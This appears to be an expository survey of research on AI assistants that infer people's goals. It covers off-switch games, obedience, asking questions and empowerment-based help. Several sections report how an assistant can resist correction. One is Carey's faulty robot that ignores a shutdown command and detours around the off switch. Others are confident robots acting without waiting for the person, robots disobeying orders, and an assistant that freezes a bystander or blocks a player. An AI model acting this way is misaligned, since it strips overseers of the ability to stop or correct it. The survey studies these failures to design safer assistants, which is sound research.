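Simulations by Yang and colleagues show that an assistant helping one person can restrict another whose goal it doesn't consider. The most powerful version of the assistant could move any box on the grid and freeze a bystander for three steps at a time, leaving the bystander unable to pursue its own goal. When the assistant tried to infer the user's goal, it reduced the bystander's influence in 96 of 100 layouts, compared with 27 when it tried to increase the user's empowerment instead. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inference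 assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer, and froze the bystander to remove it.

These figures are about bystanders, so they don't show that goal inference reduced the user's influence. They also depend on comparing the assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so the result counts as disempowerment. The bystander would also have stayed in the corner with no assistant.

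## Why the mistake may not be corrected

A person who waits beside a blocked goal reveals nothing more about what they want, so the assistant has no reason to unblock it. Other people keep acting, and the assistant misreads what they do. Suppose the robot at the four doors gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.3, so it opens B and keeps the other doors shut. The person wants to go through C, but B is now the only way out of the room, so they leave through B to look for another route. The robot evaluates this step as though every door were open, giving it a probability of 0.6 if the person's goal is B and 0.3 if it is C. The odds of B against C therefore double, from 2:1 to 4:1.

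The step is no evidence for B, because anyone who wants to leave will use the only open door. The step is equally likely under B and C, so the odds should not change. The robot has ignored its own effect on what the person did. If it keeps helping this way, it will narrow the person's choices further and treat each forced choice as agreement.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A version of this loop occurs in the assistive multi-armed bandit, Chan and colleagues' game in which a robot chooses for a person who is still learning what they like. The robot sees the person's requests but not the rewards. Every option stays available, so a lasting mistake can come only from what the person and the robot learn or fail to learn. If the person always requests whatever has looked best so far and the robot copies their most frequent request, the two can settle on the worse option permanently.

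A robot that fetches someone's lunch might bring whichever dish they have requested most often, and settle ties by the latest request. A familiar sandwich is always worth 0.5 to them. A new soup is worth 1 on 70 per cent of days and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.7. The person tries the soup first, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is bad. If it is, the average they have seen for the soup is 0, so the next day they ask for the sandwich. Each dish now has one request, and the robot brings the sandwich because it was requested last. The person learns nothing new about the soup and asks for the sandwich again, which puts the sandwich ahead. From then on they lose an average of 0.2 a day compared with having the soup.

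Even without the robot, this person abandons the soup for good as soon as bad days outnumber good ones, which happens with probability 3/7, or about 0.43. The robot makes this outcome slightly less likely. If the first few bowls were good, the person has requested soup more often than the sandwich, so the robot keeps bringing soup for a while after they switch to the sandwich, and those extra bowls may lead them to choose soup again.

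The robot does cause harm if the person experiments. Suppose that one day in ten they ask for the lunch that looks worse to them. Without the robot, they would eventually discover that the soup is better, and they would average about 0.68 a day. But once they have asked for the sandwich much more often than the soup, the robot treats each request for soup as a slip and brings the sandwich. The person's average stays at 0.5 because the robot has prevented the experiments that would have shown both of them that the soup is better.

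### When ignoring the learning does worse than no help

Chan and colleagues tested the problem in simulated games with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. They trained the robot, a neural network, to help one kind of simulated person and then paired it with other kinds. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward, compared with the same person choosing alone.

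| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
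| Near-optimal learning strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that ignored their learning than with no robot. The person who sometimes experiments lost the most, as the lunch example would suggest. The exception, the upper-credible-limit learner, matters because researchers have used that strategy to model how people behave in such games. The Gittins learner did worse with a robot even when the robot had the right model. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to their approximate training method, since the robot could have matched the learner's unaided performance by passing every request through.

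It was not always enough for the robot to recognise that people learn, either. The learner who experimented occasionally benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model of them. But a robot trained on that learner also helped three of the other four.

The robot's beliefs became less accurate, in addition to the rewards being lower. In a separate test, a program watched five choices and estimated how good each option was. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option, its estimate for three of the five learners was worse than before it had seen any choices.

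In a variant where the robot could either choose for the person or let them choose, a robot that modelled the person's learning first tried the options evenly so that the person could see how good they were. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally took the option they seemed to prefer. The robot that assumed the person already knew how good the options were skipped the first stage.

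Correction also depends on how much the person's choices reveal about what they want. Chan and colleagues proved that if the robot picks a wrong option with probability at most f, the person's choices must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N options is best. With four options and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is at least 0.8 bits. In their simulations, assisted people missed less reward when their early choices carried more of this information (a correlation of −0.82). But every person in these simulated games was a short program, and the games had no lasting consequences apart from what the players learned.

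### Why uncertainty gives a reason to stop

People can also correct an assistant by telling it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot designed to help people would let them stop it. The robot is considering one action, worth an unknown amount U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

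A rational person who knows U switches the robot off only when U is negative. Compared with the better of its other two choices, the robot therefore gains

min{ E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] }

by waiting, where E is the average under its own belief. Suppose it gives the action a probability of 0.8 of being worth 10 and 0.2 of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person will stop the action in the bad case. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

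The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the probability that the action is good is 0.97, as in the robot's mistaken belief in door B, waiting is worth 9.7 and acting at once is worth 9.1. At a probability of 1 the two are equal, and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting.

People make mistakes, which can make acting worth more than waiting for their decision. Suppose the person decides wrongly one time in ten. The less confident robot should still wait, because waiting is now worth 6.8 and acting is worth 4. For the more confident robot, waiting is worth 8.67 and acting is worth 9.1, so it acts without waiting for the person. If its belief in B is false, it does this when the person most needs to stop it.

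Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if a random event, such as lightning, overruled it equally often.

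Ignoring a person can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's calculations, the person got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful. This loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

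The model also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related argument that MIRI, an AI safety organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, made in a dispute with Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. MIRI argued that once an assistant has learned everything it can from watching people, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to them. That may be harmless if the assistant has learned the right goal, but if its assumptions were wrong, it can end up certain of the wrong goal and without that reason to defer.

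### Orders under a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies repeated orders instead of a single decision. In each round a person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or takes the action it estimates the person would prefer. The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys, which is close to the no-help baseline because a robot that always obeys does exactly as well as the person's own decisions.

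If its model is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better when the person makes mistakes, but only by disobeying some orders. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but it also learns more slowly because the person's orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

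The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, such a robot disobeyed more than it should have, because it could not represent the reason for some orders and treated them as mistakes. The person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

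They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have obeyed given those preferences. A robot that estimates preferences this way should nearly always obey a first order, unless no preferences in its model could make that order the best choice. If the robot finds many orders it would have refused, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and about as well when none were.

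### A shutdown command that changes nothing

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these guarantees depend on the parts of the robot most likely to be faulty. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the person's orders suggest about θ.

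One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person gains at most 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever they do. If leaving the robot in its box is worth 0, they are better off without it.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot receives the command to shut down, updates its belief about θ and carries on, because carrying on seems better to it whichever value θ has. Carey then considered a robot hard-wired to obey the switch. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. They get 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

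The protection lasts only while the robot can't avoid the off switch. If the faulty robot can bypass the state in which the switch works, it does, because it expects people to sometimes press the switch by mistake. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down would make working robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if the detour slightly reduces its reward, but fails if the detour increases its reward even slightly.

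Carey also found a gap in the test of the first ten orders. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and always carries out the worse of them. Whenever the person orders the better action, the robot counts the order as one it predicted correctly, so it passes the test with a perfect score and keeps carrying out the worse action. Carey proposed a small shutdown module that engineers could check separately, and that would work even if the rest of the robot's reasoning contained serious errors. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module, because, as in the detour example, it may avoid the module if it has a reason to.

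*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the disagreement as a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. It can be a feature when a robot with a sound model overrules a toddler, and a bug when a robot with a sign error in its model overrules an engineer. Both robots are following their best estimate of what the person wants, and neither can use that estimate alone to determine whether it is right. This is a strong argument for a shutdown switch that doesn't depend on the estimate.

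### Later work on deference

Several researchers have since relaxed the assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) went beyond the original model of how people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate the person's preferences from a signal they send. It confirms that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If their rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but not necessarily sufficient. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain robot might still not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people want.

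An assistant may also know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

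If the assistant always asks permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Here even a perfectly rational person gains from an assistant that sometimes doesn't defer. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less often. But these results assume that the two play the best possible pair of strategies and that the assistant has the payoffs right. If the assistant had a sign error like the one Carey describes, acting without permission would only remove a check on that error.

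Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what it takes for a shutdown command to protect someone:

- The assistant has to be obedient, so that it shuts down whenever the person asks.
- The person has to be vigilant, which means that they ask whenever letting the assistant continue would be worse for them, on average, than stopping it.
- The assistant has to be cautious, so that shutting it down leaves the person no worse off on average than some neutral level.

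Without the last condition, an assistant could put itself in a position where stopping it does harm, like the robot already holding up one end of a table. Carey and Everitt proved that an assistant that meets all three conditions leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. Obedience and vigilance also protect people whose goals change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant. These people do at least as well as they would by shutting the assistant down, though this may still be worse than never having had it.

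Carey and Everitt also proposed training an assistant to meet these conditions directly. This is difficult because the definitions of vigilance and caution include the person's true preferences. A designer who knew those preferences could build an assistant that acted on them, and would have much less need for a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt suggested approximations instead, such as penalizing side effects to encourage caution.

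### People who adapt or stop resisting

People find it hard to stay vigilant when an assistant does most of the work. In the shared-control studies described earlier, some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study stopped steering without noticing. Some participants in Javdani and colleagues' study left most of the movement to a robot programmed on the assumption that they would steer as if they had no help.

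With such a model, the robot can treat a lack of resistance as evidence that its guess is right. Suppose it assumes that a person lets a movement continue with probability 0.9 if it leads to their goal and 0.3 if it doesn't. Three movements without resistance then raise the odds on its guess from 1:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 0.96. But if the person has given up pushing and would let any movement continue with probability 0.9, their lack of resistance is not evidence about the goal, and the robot's belief should have stayed at 0.5. The robot becomes more confident as the person resists less, and this confidence makes it harder to push against.

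The experiments give no direct evidence of how often people leave a wrong guess uncorrected. Dragan and Srinivasa's students were quick to resist a wrong prediction, but the researchers had told them which object to grasp. Someone at home who wanted the bottle might accept the cup rather than resist, and the robot would record a success.

People can also adapt in ways that make them easier to help. In the bandit simulations, the person who repeated an option after a win and switched after a loss did not learn very well alone, but the robot could infer from each request whether the last option had won. Chan and colleagues proved that, in games where each reward is either 0 or 1, a robot that understands this habit can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward. A person could learn to send such signals deliberately, but they would depend on the robot interpreting them correctly.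 In the simulations, the person with this habit gained 3.75 points with a robot that understood it and lost 1.97 with one that assumed they already knew what they wanted.

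## Asking, waiting and hedging before acting

An assistant that is unsure of a person's goal can ask, watch for longer, or start on something useful for several possible goals while it finds out more. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that an assistant chooses well among these options when its plan accounts for its uncertainty and for what it may learn later.

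In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for a person who is busy elsewhere and can't answer questions yet. The robot doesn't know whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry filling, but every pie needs dough. So it makes the dough, waits until the person is free, asks about the filling and then bakes the pie.

Suppose, using invented times, that the dough takes 20 minutes, filling and baking take another 40, and the person will be free to answer questions in 20. If the robot guesses a filling straight away, the pie is ready after 60 minutes but is the right one only one time in three. If the robot stands idle until it can ask, the person gets the right pie after 80 minutes. If it makes the dough while it waits and then asks, they get the right pie after 60 minutes.

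Shah and colleagues contrast this with reward learning, in which a system first learns what a person wants and then acts on it. With two separate stages, the system either waits for an answer before making the dough or chooses a filling without one. An assistant that learns and acts in a single process can work out which steps depend on the answer and postpone only those.

As Laidlaw and colleagues note, Shah and colleagues also showed that helping a person whose behaviour follows a fixed rule is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, the model of decisions under hidden information that Fern and colleagues had used. Asking, watching and baking are then all actions with an expected reward, and the assistant takes the one with the highest. That action can be hard to find, and *More Than Irrational* points out that standard planning methods often struggle when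 an assistant must plan over a large space of beliefs about a person.

### What a question is worth

An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. Take the earlier values, where the right help is worth 1 to the person, the wrong help 0, and being left alone 0.6. If the assistant gives its best guess a probability of p, it can act on the guess for an average of p or do nothing for 0.6. A truthful answer lets it give the right help for certain, so the question is worth

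1 − max(p, 0.6).

When the assistant is 50% sure it has guessed the person's goal, it would do nothing if it couldn't ask, and it should ask if the question's burden on the person, in time and annoyance, is less than 0.4. When it is 97% sure, it would act without asking, and it should ask only if that burden is below 0.03.

As with the off switch, false confidence removes the robot's reason to consult the person. The robot that was 97 per cent sure of door B would expect to gain almost nothing by asking. But if the person wanted door C, an answer would be worth 0.6 to them even if it only persuaded the robot to stand aside.

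Unreliable answers make this worse. Suppose there are two possible goals and the person's answer is right four times in five, perhaps because the question is confusing. If the robot's belief that the person wants B is 0.5, it acts on the answer and is right 80 per cent of the time, so the question is still worth 0.2. If its belief is 0.97, a contradicting answer lowers that only to 0.89. The robot would open B whatever the person said, so the question is worth nothing, even if asking takes no time or effort. The robot would have to think the answer about 96 per cent reliable for it to change what the robot does.

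Clear questions are therefore more useful than confusing ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that chooses questions people find easy to answer. In simulations and a user study, the method also helped a robot learn people's preferences faster.

Watching gives the assistant weaker evidence than asking, but it doesn't interrupt the person. Suppose each step the person takes has a 0.6 probability of being towards B if they want B, and 0.3 if they want A. Starting from even odds, seeing a step towards B raises the assistant's belief in B to about 0.67, and seeing any other step raises its belief in A to about 0.64. Acting on the more likely goal is then worth 0.65 on average, which is 0.05 more than leaving the person alone, so watching one step before acting is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 0.05. Watching several steps is worth more,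 but never more than the 0.4 gained from a truthful answer.

### Helping with what several goals share

*NOPA* is a home-help system whose reward weighs all the goals it has inferred, and it looks for steps that many of those goals share. A neural network compares the home's current state with its starting state and proposes 20 possible goals. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something else, the system discards that goal, and when none are left it draws 20 new ones.

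The system then scores each possible subgoal, such as a plate on the kitchen table, using the formula

p × (steps the person would need − steps the helper needs) − steps the helper needs − 5 × disturbance.

Here p is the share of current proposals that include the subgoal, and the bracketed term is set to zero if the helper would be slower than the person. Disturbance is how much further the subgoal would take the home from its original state.

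Suppose the person would need 30 steps to put a plate in its place and the helper would need 8. Ignoring disturbance, this subgoal scores 14 if every proposal includes it. If half the proposals put the plate on the kitchen table and half on the coffee table, taking it to either one scores only 3. If the person would need 20 steps to get the plate and the helper could bring it in 5, bringing it scores 10, because the person needs the plate in hand under every proposal. In one of the paper's examples, the helper hands over plates when it is unsure which table the person wants.

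The disturbance term rewards the helper for undoing the effects of a wrong guess. If it has picked up a fork and then infers that the person has enough forks, it improves its score by putting the fork back. Without this term, the helper caused 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the home, though the effect on speed was small. Unlike the assistant that left a block on the person's goal, this helper can gain by correcting its mistake even when it has too little evidence to do anything else.

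The researchers tested the system in 100 simulated tasks in two apartments not used in its training. They measured how much faster a simulated person finished with help than alone, so a helper that slowed the person down would have scored below zero. A helper given the goal in advance cut the time by more than half. Among the methods that had to infer the goal, *NOPA* gave the largest speedup, ahead of one that acted only on the most probable goal. The advantage of considering several goals was greater when the network had trained on less data and guessed less accurately.

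Ten people then controlled the main character in 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same. The speedup from *NOPA* did not differ significantly between real and simulated people, but ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Discarding proposals that don't fit also lets the system abandon a wrong guess quickly, whereas a robot that accumulates evidence for B may need to see many contrary steps first. But the system's new proposals come from the same network, which learned from recordings of five kinds of chore, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, and was tested on the same five. If someone took out the plates to pack them for a house move, their actions would keep contradicting the helper's proposals, but the helper would never propose the right goal.

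### Combining what people say and do

People often give an assistant information without being asked, but they leave a lot out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes CLIPS, an assistant that interprets an instruction using what the person has been doing. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. For each possible goal and plan, a language model estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions, in the same kind of Bayesian update as before.

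In one puzzle, a person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem they want. An assistant that takes the request literally fetches one key, while CLIPS fetches both. In another, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two, and CLIPS picks the one that leads to both gems they might want.

CLIPS updates its belief about the person's goal only on what the person says and does, given the situation the assistant has helped to create. It doesn't count its own behaviour as evidence, because an assistant that did could infer from its own inaction that the person's goal requires no help.

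They tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems and on 25 household problems, and compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions. The table gives the average probability each version assigned to the true goal and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS's plan.

| Evidence used | Puzzles: true goal | Puzzles: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
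|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

A hundred people also judged 15 puzzles each and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS could not have averaged 1, because in some problems the words and actions fit several goals equally well. The comparison shows that a single instruction makes help much more accurate. It doesn't show whether any of the less accurate versions left people worse off than working alone, because it has no trials in which the person did so.

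When CLIPS is unsure, it can hedge but never asks. It uses the same shortcut as hindsight optimisation, planning as though the goal is about to become clear anyway, so a question would only waste time. The paper proposes planning over future beliefs instead, which would make it useful for the assistant to gather information and eventually to ask clarifying questions.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

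CLIPS considered every possible goal in turn, which is impossible in Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game because it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. It learns to plan by simulating sequences of moves and scoring them against these predictions. Because it makes a prediction for each place, it can predict the foundations confidently while its predictions for the decorations are still very uncertain. For example, it digs out a foundation once the player has outlined it, since this requires little information about the rest of the house.

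To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated player that behaved like a real one. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined a program that imitated them with one that planned ahead. Simulated players that were almost perfectly rational predicted real people's moves poorly, and assistants trained with them were the least helpful to the other simulated players.

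Working alone, the simulated player completed 90.0 per cent of the house in 245 actions. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help, the player did only slightly better, completing 90.4 per cent in 241 actions. With AssistanceZero, the player completed 92.6 per cent in 179 actions.

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in varying orders: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Each person had already built the same house once for practice, so they knew exactly what they wanted, which makes an assistant's job easier.

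AssistanceZero cannot ask questions in the game, but it learns from corrections. In one session it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. Guessing first and correcting later works here because breaking a misplaced block takes one action. It would be a bad way to choose which wall of a real house to knock down, because that mistake is hard to undo.

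Training could also teach an assistant to get in the player's way. After an earlier method worked poorly, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the player from placing blocks and placing them itself. Waiting for the player to act would then reduce the assistant's reward, even if it could learn a lot by waiting.

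### Guarantees for an assistant that asks when it is lost

If one wrong action can do irreparable damage, an assistant can't learn by trying things out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without other information, an assistant can't know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee that it will do well.

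Plaut and colleagues give the assistant a mentor, who shows it what they would do whenever it asks. The assistant asks if the mentor hasn't already shown it the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it acts alone. The researchers proved that, over time, the gap between the assistant's average reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks.

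The proof assumes that a mentor is always there to answer and that their behaviour follows one of a limited class of rules. It also assumes what the paper calls local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding disaster after taking action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant L and any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

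In words, what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

The assistant may also take a very long time to become independent. The bound on the number of questions it asks over T steps is proportional to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and more than 500,000 if n is 10.

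This rule for asking doesn't depend on how sure the assistant is of a goal, so it might catch a mistake that calculating the value of a question would miss. A robot that is 97 per cent sure that a person wants door B would still ask if it had never seen anyone behave this way. But suppose it has often been in the same room with people who wanted B, and the mentor told it to open B each time. If the next person looks the same but wants C, the situation seems familiar and the robot opens B without asking. Local generalisation fails here unless the description of the situation includes the person's goal, which the robot doesn't know.

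The guarantee also compares the assistant with its mentor. If the mentor is the person receiving the help, an assistant that matches their decisions gives them roughly what they would have achieved alone, though it may save them effort. A cautious designer would consider that a good result, because it rules out large average losses over the long run.

### Guarantees for a person and an assistant who learn together

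Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which a person and an assistant have to develop a shared language from scratch. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees.

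If both follow the paper's algorithms for T rounds, their expected total reward is at least

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − shortfall,

where the shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4) and so becomes negligible per round. If the two agree on a code beforehand, it grows only as about the square root of T. The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger factor unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because the assistant can have only one response to each action. If the person has ten possible actions, the pair can use at most ten different responses, and the goal is to choose the ten that together satisfy the most preferences. This has the same form as a well-known problem about covering as many items as possible with a limited number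 of sets, for which earlier work had already proved that 63 per cent is the limit.

A guaranteed minimum of 63 per cent does not ensure that the person gains from having an assistant. If the best pair of strategies would earn 0.9 a round, the guarantee is only about 0.57, less than the 0.6 that the person in the running example gets alone. The best pair would have to earn about 0.95 for the guarantee to reach 0.6. The algorithms may do much better than the guarantee in practice.

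The theorem also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If preferences can respond to what the pair has done, there are games in which every algorithm keeps falling further behind the best fixed code. In the simplest such game, the person has one of three preferences but only two signals, and the pair scores 1 when the assistant names the right preference. For any sequence of preferences, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But an opponent who knows how the pair has played so far can always choose a preference that they will get right at most half the time. On average, the pair therefore scores at least one sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed code, however long they practise.

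This is a worst case, since real people don't choose their preferences to defeat an assistant. But their tastes do respond to what an assistant gives them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. It also doesn't cover an assistant that never finds out how well it did, like the robot in the lunch example.

### When asking is not enough

Questions take up the time that help is supposed to save. The building game has 1,100 places for a block, and the simulated player needed only 245 actions to build most of a house alone, so an assistant that asked about every place would be worse than none. Asking about a lasting preference can justify the interruption when asking about a single decision would not, because the answer settles many later decisions. For the robot that is 97 per cent sure, a truthful answer is worth 0.03 for one visit, but 0.3 if the person will want the same door on the next ten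 visits.

Some people can't give a useful answer because they are still learning what they want. The person in the lunch example, after one bad bowl of soup, would sincerely say that they prefer the sandwich, and a robot that trusted them completely would never bring soup again. Trying soup again would help them more than another question, although they may not want it so soon after a bad bowl.

A question can also leave out the right answer. If the robot asks "A or B?" and the person wants C, they may pick B because it is on the way to C, and the robot becomes more confident that they want B. An open question, or a third option of "neither", at least gives them a way to object.

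The robot also needs a reason to offer that option. Suppose it sets aside a probability of 0.1 for goals it hasn't thought of and scales down the rest, so that its belief in B falls from 0.97 to about 0.87. If the person says "neither", it stands aside and they get 0.6. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 on average, while acting on B is worth 0.87, so asking adds about 0.09, three times as much as before.

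Keeping some probability in reserve for a goal the robot can't describe is harder than setting it aside in the first place. Each time the person moves, the robot has to judge how likely that movement would be if they had such a goal. If it assumes they would then be equally likely to take any step, every purposeful step towards B shrinks the reserve, and the robot can still end up too confident to ask.

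## Helping without guessing the goal

Even without information about where a person wants to go, a robot can open doors, clear corridors and keep out of the way. These actions help with many goals, including ones the robot's designers never thought of. Du and colleagues based a training method on this idea, rewarding the assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, meaning the person's influence over what happens next.

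### Rewarding the assistant for the person's influence

The assistant learns to maximise the long-run total of

R(s) = R₀(s) + c E(s),

where E(s) is the person's empowerment in state s. R₀ covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as a penalty for collisions, and c sets how strongly empowerment counts. The assistant keeps no list of goals, so it can't leave the true one off.

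In the grid where blocks could trap a simulated person, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Only different outcomes count, so if doors C and D lead to the same place, opening D adds nothing once C is open.

Counting final positions doesn't work for a moon lander, because almost every simulated flight ends somewhere slightly different. So for their landing game's copilot, the researchers simulated ten random flights from the current state and measured the variance of the final positions. This is quick enough to compute that the copilot can learn while someone plays. They checked the measure on a swinging pendulum whose empowerment was already known, and variance and empowerment were both highest when the pendulum stood upright.

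But variance can increase when the assistant opens a useless door. Suppose the room is at 0 on a line, door B leads to −1, and doors C and D both lead to the same place at +1. A simulated person either stays put or tries one of the four doors, all with equal probability. With only B and C open, the variance of their final position is 0.4. Opening D raises it to 0.56 because the person is now more likely to end at +1, even though they can't get anywhere new.

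Variance can also come from chance rather than control. If gusts of wind scattered the lander in one part of the sky, simulated flights from there would end far apart, and the copilot would steer towards that area even though the pilot had less control there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes noise is low and the same everywhere. On the block grid, an assistant using the variance measure still freed the person from the corner in 99 per cent of trials and from the centre in all of them. It took an average of 8.8 and 6.7 steps respectively, compared with 5.2 and 4.8 with the more accurate estimate, and it occasionally put a block on the goal.

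### Maximising another agent's choices

Simulating random moves requires a working model of the environment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed an assistant that learns from observation alone. It tries to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible, which they measure in three ways:

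- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so unlikely states count for less.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Suppose the leader could end up in any of four rooms, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Discrete choice is 4 and entropic choice is about 1.4 bits. If all four rooms were equally likely, discrete choice would still be 4, but entropic choice would be 2 bits.

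An assistant could raise the entropy of the shared situation just by moving unpredictably. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate the leader's entropic choice with the assistant's own actions treated as known.

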